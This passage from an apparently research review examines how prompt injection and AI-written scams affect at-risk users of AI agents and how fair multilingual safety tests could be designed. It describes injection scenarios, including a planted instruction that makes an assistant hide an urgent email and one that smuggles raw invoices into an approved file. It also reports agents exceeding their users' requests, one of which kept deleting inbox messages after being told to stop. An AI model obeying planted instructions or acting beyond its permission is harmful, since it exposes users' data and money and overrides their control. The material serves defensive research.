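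Some participants limited their risk by keeping the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents. Warford and colleagues found the same kind of withdrawal in most at-risk groups. Keeping the agent away from these things reduces what an attacker can steal, but the agent then doesn't help with some of the tasks where privacy from a human helper matters most. The participants wanted the agent to explain its plans and check with them before doing anything hard to undo. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important."

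People can gain privacy when AI replaces a human helper. For a larger study, *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT*, Sharma, Ide and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 blind and low-vision people in the United States between November 2024 and January 2025. Participants used AI tools to read things they would otherwise have had to show someone, including mammogram reports, tax documents and pregnancy tests. One man used to hand his phone to strangers when he needed directions and worried about what else they might tap.

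The participants were cautious about trusting AI. One woman said she trusted it less than her family but more than volunteers. Another participant uploaded documents in several parts so that a single leak wouldn't reveal everything. A man who received disability benefits did not share photos from an expensive restaurant with AI because he feared someone might use them to take his benefits away. An agent that can search all of a person's photos and email would make such choices harder, unless the user can exclude particular files.

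AI's mistakes also had personal consequences. One participant's tool read a pregnancy test as positive several times, then as negative after more photos. People who use AI to avoid asking anyone else may have nobody to check its answer.

Research on older adults finds a similar mix of interest and caution. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025), which draws on earlier studies, reports that older people are increasingly open to using agents but worry about relying on them too much and want to stay in control, especially in health matters. *GrandGuard* (2026) reviews earlier interviews in which participants repeatedly expressed fear of scams and manipulation. In one of these studies, people discussing a voice-based health chatbot were worried that devices overheard their conversations and unsure where their information would go.

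Members of one household may disagree about how much information an agent should have. In *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025), families discussed agents meant to protect them. Parents worried more than their children about privacy and the misuse of information, and one mother feared that an agent might expose the family's financial or travel details. Parents and children both wanted to keep talking to each other about safety instead of leaving it to the agent. Households using such an agent would still need to decide who can see the information it holds.

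An attack on a journalist can also harm the journalist's sources. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) reports that newsroom staff use personal or public AI tools outside their employer's approved systems. If a reporter connected such a tool to her work email, an attacker could use a planted instruction to reach her sources' messages without passing through any of the newsroom's defences.

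For *The GenAI Catch-22*, Reisjå and Løvlie (2026) interviewed managers and journalists in Norwegian newsrooms over ten months around the 2025 parliamentary election. They warn that heavy use of AI could erode the expertise journalists need to monitor it. The study covers editorial work, not attacks, but the same loss of skill could make a reporter worse at noticing that her agent has left out or changed something.

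*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) evaluates language models' answers to questions about partner abuse. Good advice could help a survivor find spyware or secure an account. But testing answers can't show whether abusers already use agents in the ways described above. Finding that out would require asking survivors or the people who support them.

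### Does calling people vulnerable do harm?

Some people object to sorting users into vulnerable groups because the label can be insulting, and companies or relatives may use it to justify taking useful tools away. At the workshop that Jenkins and colleagues describe, some experts found terms such as "vulnerability" clarifying, while others thought them stigmatising. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* cites evidence that older people who absorb negative stereotypes about their age think less of themselves and have a higher risk of mental health problems.

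The studies of blind users show how overprotection could harm them. If a developer barred blind people from using agents because of the risk, they would lose a tool that completed over half of their commands. Some would have to go back to showing their bank letters to relatives or strangers, which would bring back the risks of relying on a helper.

People who support at-risk users have for years had to balance protecting them with respecting their choices. One worker at an organisation for trafficking survivors suggested that clients turn off location sharing on their phones but left the choice to them, saying, "We don't want to be telling them what to do." Some older adults have accepted monitoring in their homes because it let them live independently, a preference that an outsider who cared only about privacy would have misjudged.

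But treating everyone the same can also leave some people less safe. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) tested language models and found a consistent safety gap for highly vulnerable users across models and subjects. The gap remained when the model was told about the user's circumstances in different ways. The tests measured the safety of models' responses, not their resistance to attackers, but the results suggest that an average over all users can hide a problem that affects only some of them.

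The objection applies most strongly to restrictions on a whole group, and much less to protections that respond to a situation and that anyone can choose. A developer could offer separate profiles on a shared phone, spoken summaries before a payment, or a page listing everyone who can give the agent commands, without asking about a user's age or disability. Jenkins and colleagues add that anyone can become more exposed as they trust an agent more and tell it more, so many people outside the usual categories would benefit too.

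Optional protections only help people who know they need them. A woman whose husband secretly reads her messages through an agent won't look for a setting that stops him. A safe default would probably help more against dangers like this. For example, the agent could regularly remind its user which people and devices have access, though an abuser holding the phone might see the reminder first.

### What a protective setting costs

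Apple's Lockdown Mode is an example of an optional protection. Apple introduced it in September 2022 for the few people who might face the most sophisticated attacks, such as government spyware. It blocks FaceTime calls from new contacts, some web technologies and most types of attachment in the Messages app, which leaves spyware fewer ways into the phone.

Mader, Eichenmüller and colleagues (2026) studied what living with these restrictions is like. One of them, a computer scientist, used an iPhone in its normal mode for a month, then kept a journal while using it in Lockdown Mode for three months in 2023. None of the researchers was an at-risk user. They chose this method because a field study with people whom governments might be targeting could have put them in more danger.

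On most days, the researcher noticed little difference, but the occasional problems were sometimes serious. During a hike, the map disappeared from the website that showed the route, and he had to rely on a friend to navigate. He could have exempted the website, but Apple's warning discouraged him.

In Lockdown Mode, Messages blocked PDF and Word files and users couldn't make exceptions, so they could open an important document in the app only by turning the mode off for the whole phone. A journalist who regularly receives documents from new sources might turn it off and never turn it back on. She could use another app, such as Signal, which Lockdown Mode doesn't restrict in the same way, but Apple didn't suggest this in its warnings.

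The phone also sent frequent notifications about harmless events, such as a friend's phone trying to share contact details. None of them identified an attack. A person under real threat might find them frightening at first and then ignore them. The researcher blamed Lockdown Mode for faults it hadn't caused, including when an app failed to sell him a transit ticket.

Apple said little about which attacks the mode stops or why it restricts particular features. Mader and colleagues associate this with a "paternalistic" approach to security, in which experts decide what users need without considering what they value. This approach can also mislead people about what they are protected from. With the mode on, the phone still shared the user's name and photo by default, and a conversation could switch from encrypted messages to ordinary text messages without a clear warning.

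Lockdown Mode may still be worth these drawbacks to someone a government is targeting. Apple said in March 2026 that it knew of no successful commercial spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode. The FBI also failed to get into a US reporter's seized iPhone that had the mode turned on, although the mode may not have been the reason. It works on fairly old iPhones too, which helps people who can't afford a new one. But the experience of one technically skilled man who was not in danger can't show how the trade-off feels to people in danger.

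Lockdown Mode would probably do little against prompt injection, which doesn't need a flaw in the phone's software. ChatGPT has a separate setting with the same name, which OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes as a way to stop injections from sending private data to an attacker. OpenAI released it to organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

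ChatGPT's version turns off or limits outside connections, including live web access, links to other apps and Agent Mode, which carries out tasks for the user. ChatGPT can then browse only stored copies of pages. Since these limits apply whether or not the model recognises an attack, they should protect Amharic and English speakers' data equally well. Few of the protections that researchers have tested in several languages can offer such equal protection. A planted instruction could still distort the answer a user gets.

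In Lockdown Mode, the user gives up most of what makes ChatGPT an agent. OpenAI says most people don't need the setting, and gives executives and security teams at prominent organisations as examples of those who might. Administrators at such organisations can keep particular apps, and particular actions within them, available in Lockdown Mode, but the announcement mentions no equivalent for personal accounts. A freelance journalist or an activist without an employer may therefore have to give up more features than an executive for the same protection.

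People who depend on an agent would also lose more by turning it off than people who use it for convenience. Without Agent Mode, a sighted person can fill in a form herself, which may take a few extra minutes, but a blind person may find the same form unusable with a screen reader and have to give a relative her password.

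## Experiments and loss data: can users catch an attack?

Users are often the last check on their agents, whether an agent asks for approval or only reports what it has done. In recent experiments, most people missed most attacks when they had to notice them unprompted, and many approved unsafe requests. The wording and layout of the request seemed to matter more than the user's age or education, although the experiments included few older people.

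### Do people notice a hijacked agent?

Users may see very few signs that an agent has been hijacked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a public hacking competition, describes a scenario in which a user asks her assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted instruction makes the assistant mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise normal summary.

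Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice attacks like this. They recruited 303 people online, and each used an agent for three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. An attack had compromised the agent in every task. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among people who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7% correctly described the attack.

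The paper presents the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it also counts 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having noticed an attack. The 8.6% is therefore probably a share of tasks. The paper also gives inconsistent sizes for the groups that saw different warnings, so the exact rates are uncertain. Because every task included an attack, some of the "unsure" answers could have been false alarms.

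Stronger warnings helped a little. A reminder next to every response raised the share of people who noticed the attack to 20%, and a dialog box that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious raised it to 25%. The dialog box worked best where people could easily check the output. It raised the share from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in a task where the email agent leaked private information and deleted the evidence. Some people who missed the attack said the warnings had made them trust the system more.

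| Group | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | 9.4% |
| Aged 35 or over | 5.5% |
| Bachelor's degree or less | 10.7% |
| Master's degree or doctorate | 4.6% |
| Technical experts | 6.8% |
| Other users | 9.6% |

We can learn almost nothing about retired people from the age result, because more than half of the older group was aged 35 to 44 and only 20 participants were 55 or over. The result could also be due to chance, since Li and colleagues tested ten factors. The education result is stronger. Li and colleagues suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of an agent's work and assume it is working honestly. But only 33 participants had no degree, and everyone had to be fluent in English, so the study can't show how people with little schooling or poor English would do.

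Even if the age gap is real, it barely changes the risk. The younger group missed 90.6% of attacks and the older group missed 94.5%, so if everything else were equal, the older group's expected loss would be 4% higher.

People may do better overseeing an agent than acting alone when the website itself is manipulative. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks themselves and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator agent. According to a later summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), oversight helped them avoid manipulative designs but also narrowed their attention and took more mental effort.

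### What people approve

Hossain and colleagues studied permission requests that look harmless on their own. In their example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the user can spot the problem only if she knows what went into the file.

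The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four kinds of approval request. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
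| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People who saw the short description approved 2.3 times as many unsafe requests as people who saw the consequence. Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The adjusted difference between the last two rows favoured the summary by 7.9 points, but the interval ran from 19.7 points in favour to 3.8 against, so the further benefit of organising the information around the consequence is uncertain. The summary didn't help with violations that depended on several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests in both versions.

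Real users would probably do worse than these volunteers, whose only job was to review requests, half of which were unsafe. The better requests also take longer to read. Someone who gets 20 requests a day would spend about 5 minutes reading short descriptions, or 11 minutes reading consequence summaries.

An agent can also do more than its user asked without any attacker involved. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 US adults from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the actions a model passed on to them. A third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending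 money.

| Action the user hadn't asked for | Approved when asked about everything | Approved after a model's screening | Approved under the user's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| **All seven actions** | **40%** | **46%** | **67%** |

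People who wrote their own rules were less protected than the first group. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then mostly said yes. The last column leaves out people whose rules had already decided the outcome. When Yan counts everyone, 60% of the unrequested actions still went through, compared with 40% in the first group. Perhaps people assumed that a request that passed their own rules must be reasonable. Some approvals may also have been sensible, since a traveller might be happy for an agent to confirm her flight.

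An approval step protects people only if software enforces it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to ask her before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

### When the request is unreadable or one of many

None of these experiments compared people reading a request in their first language with people reading it in their second, so we have to infer the effect of language. Someone who can't read the requests can only approve them all, which lets every attack through, or deny them all, which makes the agent useless. Someone who reads them poorly may recognise the recipient's name and the file name but miss the difference between "summary totals" and "raw invoice rows". That person would then be much like the volunteers who saw only a short description.

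A user might ask the agent to translate the request, but an attacker who has hijacked the agent may influence the translation too. Hossain and colleagues avoid a similar problem by building their summaries from a separate record of the agent's actions and ignoring the agent's own account. A translation would also need to come from a source independent of the agent.

The closest evidence on second-language readers comes from *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), which tested whether 300 Germans and 300 Japanese people could recognise fraudulent links. An earlier version of the study had tested Americans. Native speakers translated everything except the web addresses, which stayed in Latin script and mostly used English words. The Germans fell for fewer fraudulent links than the Americans, so reading English as a second language doesn't always make people easier to fool. Japanese participants in the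 comparison groups did slightly worse than the Americans. The unfamiliar script may explain this, but the Japanese sample was also considerably older.

Even fluent readers can stop checking approval requests carefully when there are too many. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example because it showed only a command whose effects were hidden in a script.

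Yan's results suggest that reducing the number of requests isn't enough to help users catch an attack. People with their own rules saw an average of 10.9 requests, compared with 18 for people who decided on every action, yet the group with rules approved more of the actions they hadn't asked for. But an 11-minute study can't show what happens after months of requests.

Repeated requests also give an attacker more chances. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a user denies permission. If a user has a 55% chance of approving each unsafe request, independently of the others, an attack that produces three requests has a 91% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.45³). With the consequence summary, the chance is 56%.

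### A guide for people without technical training

*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, June 2026) is a guide for people who run OpenClaw but can't follow the research on its flaws. It describes seven risks and recommends a step against each.

| Risk | Main advice |
|---|---|
| The agent has too much access to the computer | Run it from a standard account, never an administrator's |
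| Malicious plugins | Use only the official store and scan every plugin |
| Prompt injection | Browse in an isolated environment and reject sensitive actions you didn't ask for |
| The agent deletes or changes data by mistake | Keep backups and require confirmation |
| Leaked access keys | Never paste keys into a chat |
| Runaway bills for using the model | Buy prepaid credit instead of linking a credit card |
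| Updates that introduce new flaws | Install security fixes immediately, but wait three to five days for other updates |

The guide comes with a plugin that automates key settings. Zheng and colleagues do not report testing whether non-technical people can follow the steps, or whether the steps or the plugin reduces successful attacks. They leave such studies to future work.

Some of the steps should work even if the user never notices an attack. A thief can't run up a bill larger than the prepaid balance, and a backup can restore deleted files. The advice on confirmation is weaker because it relies on users to recognise an action they didn't intend, and in the experiments above they often failed to. Scanning plugins has limits too. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of 67,453 submissions to OpenClaw's plugin store in which only one of three scanners had caught over 80% of the plugins that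 any scanner flagged. The guide advises installing plugins only from that store, yet its authors offer their own plugin on their website.

Some of the advice is also hard for its intended readers to follow, such as storing keys in environment variables and running a repair command after each upgrade.

### AI-written phishing

Criminals can also use AI to attack people directly. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment on the 7,741 staff of a German university. Small open models searched for public information about each person, then wrote a profile and a matching email, such as a conference invitation. The email contained a link that would have started an attack.

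Staff clicked on 10.0% of the AI-personalised emails and about 4% of the generic ones. They clicked on 24.2% of the emails that a security researcher had personalised by hand, though there were only 100 of these. The paper reports that AI personalisation raised the click rate 2.7 times, but most people who got a generic email had no public information online and may have differed in other ways. Among people who did have public information, 5.3% (32 of 600) clicked on a generic email, so AI personalisation roughly doubled the rate on this fairer comparison.

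AI's main advantage was its low cost. Each email cost about $0.03, so each click cost about $0.30, while the human writer needed about 29 minutes per click. Criminals might do better now, because Czybik and colleagues warned staff about phishing in advance and used models much weaker than today's best.

An earlier test, *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), found no gap between AI and human experts. Among 101 participants, personalised emails from AI and from experts each got clicks from 54%, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails. These rates are much higher than in Germany, probably because the participants and emails were different, so the comparison can't show whether models have improved.

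AI may also be good at building trust over time. In the romance-scam experiment from *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, the AI got about ten of the 22 volunteers (46%) to do what it asked, while a human who messaged the same people got about four (18%). With so few participants, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to send AI-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each volunteer got one to three emails, and 12 volunteers (11%) clicked on a link. Five of the nine emails tested drew clicks, according to the Reuters account republished by Carrier Management (2025).

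The older volunteers in this experiment clicked on 12 of 268 AI-written emails, or 4.5%, so AI can write emails that fool some older people. The experiment can't show that age makes people easier to fool, because it included no younger people. It also included no human-written emails for comparison. The click rate was less than half the rate for personalised emails at the German university, but that doesn't show that older people are more careful, because the emails were quite different and members of a computer club may know more about scams than most people their age.

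### Do small languages still protect people?

Bad translation used to be a useful warning sign of a scam. Finland's cyber security centre warned in 2025 that criminals could easily use AI to polish translated scams (NCSC-FI, 2025), and wrote in January 2026 that the complexity of Finnish no longer limited scammers (NCSC-FI, 2026). *A surge in scams costs Estonian people 29 million euros*, from Estonia's cyber security agency, RIA, describes a "collapse of the language barrier" in 2025, when recorded losses tripled.

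AI is only part of the reason losses tripled in Estonia, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of machine writing. RIA's *Cyberspace in 2025* reports that foreign call centres recruited Estonian speakers, and that a single scam now often involves two or three of them, posing for example as a health insurance employee and then a bank official. Estonian, as a small language, had protected people because foreigners wrote it badly and few criminals spoke it. AI weakens the first protection, but the call centres overcame the second by hiring people who spoke the language.

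Some languages may still offer protection. Gibson (2026), in *What scammers still can't fake in isiZulu*, expects that a South African's next polished scam message will almost certainly be in English. This may be because models don't write isiZulu well enough, or because criminals already reach enough people in English. An isiZulu speaker who reads English poorly may get little benefit, since she could find it harder to spot a suspicious phrase in English than in isiZulu.

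None of the phishing experiments above compares the same scam in English and a language with few speakers. Heiding and Lermen tested only English. Czybik's team told its models to work out whether each person preferred English or the local language, but didn't report click rates by language. The warnings from Finland and Estonia are good evidence that criminals can now write fluent messages in Finnish and Estonian, but they don't show how many more people each message deceives.

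### Who is targeted, who is deceived and who loses money

Ranking groups by how much money they lose to scams can't show which group is worst at spotting them, because losses also depend on how many scams each group faces and how much each scam takes. In an invented example, 100 students each get 50 scam messages a year and fall for 2% of them, losing $100 each time. A group of 100 retired people each get 20 messages and fall for 1%, losing $5,000 each time. The students fall for 100 scams and lose $10,000 in total, while the retired people fall for 20 and lose $100,000.

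Heiding and Lermen cite FBI data in which Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024. There were about 147,000 victims, who lost around $33,000 on average, though a few very large losses could account for much of that. Older people often have more savings to lose, so the total is weak evidence that they fall for scams more often. An 85-year-old retired doctor in the California experiment had also been deceived by a real scam, but he kept his money because his bank declined the transaction.

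Countries also rank differently depending on whether losses are measured as totals or averages. *AI helps cybercriminals target victims more precisely* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports a survey of 22,200 people in 15 European countries, three-quarters of whom had encountered fraud in the previous year. The survey put losses across Europe at about €50 billion, 68% of them in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, which all have large populations. But average losses were highest in Switzerland, Denmark and Belgium. These are rich countries, so criminals may find more money in their victims' accounts. Denmark's high average also suggests that a fairly small language doesn't keep losses low.

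In the same survey, 71% of people said they were good at recognising scams. Such confidence may not show that they can catch an attack, since people in the experiment by Li and colleagues who were confident they could spot problems with AI were no better than others at noticing attacks.

Only 39% of victims in the European survey told the police. If that rate applied to every group, the true number of victims would be about 2.6 times the police figure, and comparisons between groups would still be accurate. But reporting probably varies between groups, because some victims may feel ashamed, may not speak the language the police use, or may fear that their family will take over their finances. If one group has 1,000 victims and 60% report, the police record 600. If another has 2,000 victims and 20% report, they record 400, and the group with twice as many victims looks safer.

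Victims of a hijacked agent may be especially unlikely to report the attack, because they may not notice it. If the agent deletes the thief's email after obeying it, the victim also loses evidence to show the police. None of the loss figures above separates out cases in which an agent read the scam or made the payment. If an agent pays a thief using its owner's login, the bank may record it as an ordinary payment by the customer.

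## What is tested now and what a fair evaluation would need

Loss figures don't yet show which groups suffer most from hijacked agents, so anyone comparing groups has to rely mainly on tests. Few published tests compare languages, fewer compare messaging apps, and hardly any compare groups of people. Many of these tests are also too small to detect the differences that would matter.

### Most safety research covers only English

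*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main language technology conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. The lead of English-only papers grew from 5 in 2020 to 83 in 2024. The field grew quickly over those years, so the lead could have widened a lot even if English's share of the papers had stayed the same. Even languages other than English with plenty of digital text received little attention.

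About half of the English-only papers don't name the language they studied, so readers can easily mistake a result about English for a result about language models in general. Yong and colleagues want such papers to carry a disclaimer and multilingual tests to report the worst score as well as the average.

The review doesn't cover computer security conferences, where researchers publish many attacks on agents. It also ends in 2024, before the large studies that compare agents across languages.

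### The February 2025 exercise

Governments have tried to fill part of the gap. In February 2025, AI safety institutes and other official bodies finished a joint test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. One aim was to find out whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

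*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The complete set had 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Human graders accepted a response if it was relevant and didn't enable harm. On average, they accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Acceptance rates were usually slightly higher in English than in the other languages, which were all within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English.

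Privacy was an exception, with English scoring about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other. The models did worst on jailbreaks, where at least one of them gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Japanese has as much digital text as almost any language, so a shortage of text can't be the whole explanation. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points on some kinds of harm, which is more than the overall gap between English and any other language.

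These results are weak evidence about agents. The models had no tools, and the testers put the system's instructions and the attack into a single message, whereas a real agent would find the attack in an email or web page. Both models are now old, and the reported results come from one run per language. Cantonese had only 148 prompts, none of them jailbreaks, so its good result isn't comparable with the others.

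The exercise's cybersecurity part also tested whether a model's hacking skills changed when the instructions were in Japanese or Korean, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The results help in judging what criminals could do with the model, but they don't measure how well it protects its users.

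### What developers publish

When developers release a major model, they publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Recent cards contain detailed results on prompt injection but don't break them down by language or user group.

| Injection results | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and Dots |
|---|---|---|
| By language | None | None |
| By channel or setting | Coding, computer use, browser and tool use | Email for Dots, one combined figure for coding, computer use and tool use |
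| By user group | None | None |
| Repeated attempts | Up to 200 per scenario | Up to 15 per scenario on an outside benchmark |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports tests of harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. All seven languages are in the two best-resourced classes of Joshi and colleagues' ranking. Anthropic combined the results into one score. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time.

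A combined score can hide a large gap between languages. If each language counted equally, 94.67% could mean 96% in six languages and 86.7% in the seventh. Speakers of the seventh would get harmful responses more than three times as often as speakers of the other six. Anthropic presumably has the score for each language, and publishing all seven would show whether there is such a gap.

Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, work through text messages, email and Slack as well as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated injection tests in which the attacks came by email. The company ran 100 simulations, each with 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks, and no attack succeeded. With 100 simulations, this result is still compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 3% of simulations. Human testers also tried calendars, shopping sites and business software, and OpenAI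 changed the agent's rules on asking for confirmation after the testers found weaknesses. The card gives no success rate for attacks by text message.

OpenAI has also dropped two older injection tests because recent models score almost perfectly on them. These tests could still be useful in languages where models do worse.

The closest thing to a test by user group is OpenAI's separate set of tests for users under 18, which covers topics such as self-harm and eating disorders. It measures whether responses suit teenagers and doesn't include attacks on teenagers' agents. But it shows that a developer can write a standard for one group and test against it.

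### What the law requires

Neither the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act seems to require injection results by language, channel or user group. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers both the code and the act, but its card contains no such breakdown. The missing breakdown is only weak evidence of what the EU code requires, because developers send their full reports to a regulator and don't have to publish them.

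Both sets of rules focus on much larger harms. The EU code has developers assess four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. California's act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Emptying one person's account through their agent falls far below that threshold, although thousands of such thefts could add up to a large loss.

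California requires developers to list the languages a new model supports. A legislature could also require a security result for each listed language, but a developer might respond by listing fewer languages.

### Tasks people would really give an agent

A fair test needs both translated tasks and tasks that native speakers write from scratch. Translated tasks allow a direct comparison between languages, but they can misrepresent the situations people face. In the February exercise, the Canadian team found that one Cantonese prompt about violating copyright involved a T. S. Eliot poem that was already out of copyright in Canada. Machine translation into Cantonese also kept slipping into Mandarin, so a native speaker had to correct it heavily.

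Testers can reduce the bias towards English by translating tasks in both directions. In a test of English and Telugu, for example, native Telugu speakers could write half the tasks and the other half could come from English, so that each language has as many original tasks as translated ones. Testers should also vary the language of the attack separately from the language of the user's request, since the two often differ.

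The test in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for evaluating the apps and channels. The researchers ran it for the Singaporean and South Korean AI safety institutes to see whether agents leak private data during routine work, such as welcoming a new employee or booking a flight, when there is no attacker. They used versions of tools that companies use, left irrelevant files and records in place, and connected agents to a real Slack workspace. Another language model played the user and answered the agent's questions. Each institute built its own version of the test environment, which makes it easier to spot results that depend on one team's software.

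An injection test could apply this approach to the apps people rely on in each country. Testers could plant the same instruction in a forwarded WhatsApp message, a voice note, an email and a payment description, then compare how often it succeeds in each. For a Kenyan user, the payment should go through something like M-Pesa, and for a Vietnamese user, some messages should arrive on Zalo.

The test also has to separate safety from ability. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that unstable output in poorly supported languages can make basic language errors look like a safety result. Baek and colleagues deal with a similar problem by marking a safety criterion "not applicable" if the agent never reached the risky step, and they report how often this happens.

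The following invented results for 100 tasks in each language show why both figures matter:

| | English | Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches the planted instruction | 95 | 50 |
| Agent follows it | 38 | 30 |
| **Attack success, all tasks** | **38%** | **30%** |
| **Attack success, when reached** | **40%** | **60%** |

The Amharic speaker's agent is hijacked less often today only because it often fails before it reaches the attack. As it gets better at Amharic, the success rate of attacks against it could rise towards 60% unless its defences also improve.

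### The product people get

Testers should use the product as people receive it, including the free and cheap versions, because a product can behave very differently from the model behind it. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna made purchases or other transactions without permission in 33.5% of cases without OpenAI's standard rules about when to ask the user, and in 5.3% with them. Another company that builds an app on the same model may not include those rules.

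Anthropic's card shows that people don't always get the model they chose, either. When a filter suspects that a request involves hacking, Fable 5.1 passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In a coding test with an especially strong automated attacker, about 64% of requests were passed on this way. Without the injection filters that Anthropic's products normally use, attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time. All of the successes came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

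If such a filter raises more false alarms in Hindi than in English, Hindi speakers will get the less secure model more often. A test of Fable 5.1 alone would miss this, whether it used English or Hindi.

As in the phone tests, a cheaper model can resist attacks better than a more expensive one, so each version needs its own test. In the same coding test, attacks succeeded 90.9% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 19.5% of the time against the cheaper Sonnet 5, with both models reasoning before they acted.

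### How many tasks are enough

A test with 156 tasks per language, as in the joint exercise on agents, can't measure a success rate very precisely. For a rate p measured on n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

**margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )**

With 156 tasks and a measured rate of 40%, the margin of error is ±7.7 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 48%.

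Comparing two languages takes even more tasks, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose testers want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, and accept a 5% chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist. For separate sets of tasks, the number needed in each language is:

**n = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

| True rates | Tasks needed per language |
|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 95 |
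| 40% and 50% | 385 |
| 40% and 45% | 1,530 |
| 40% and 42% | 9,490 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. By this formula, a test with 156 tasks can reliably detect a gap of about 16 points, and one with the joint exercise's 38 injection tasks can detect a gap of about 30. Finding "no significant difference" in a test this small is therefore almost no evidence that two groups are equally safe.

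With translated tasks, testers can compare results on the same task in two languages, so they need fewer tasks to detect a difference. Suppose attacks succeed only in the other language on 10% of tasks and only in English on 5%, with the same result in both languages on the rest. About 470 tasks would then be enough to detect the 5-point gap. This is a strong reason to keep some translated tasks, despite their flaws.

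Repeated runs help, but they can't replace a wider range of tasks. If half of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks and half from chance, running 156 tasks ten times each reduces the margin of error from 7.7 points to 5.7, and even an unlimited number of runs would only reduce it to 5.4. Variations on one scenario also add less information than new scenarios would. If results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.5, the 176 prompts that Talokar and colleagues based on 44 scenarios would contain about as much information as 70 independent ones.

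### When the judge is wrong

Nobody can check hundreds of thousands of runs by hand, so large tests need judge models. A judge's errors distort the measured rate as follows:

**reported rate = detection × true rate + false alarms × (1 − true rate)**

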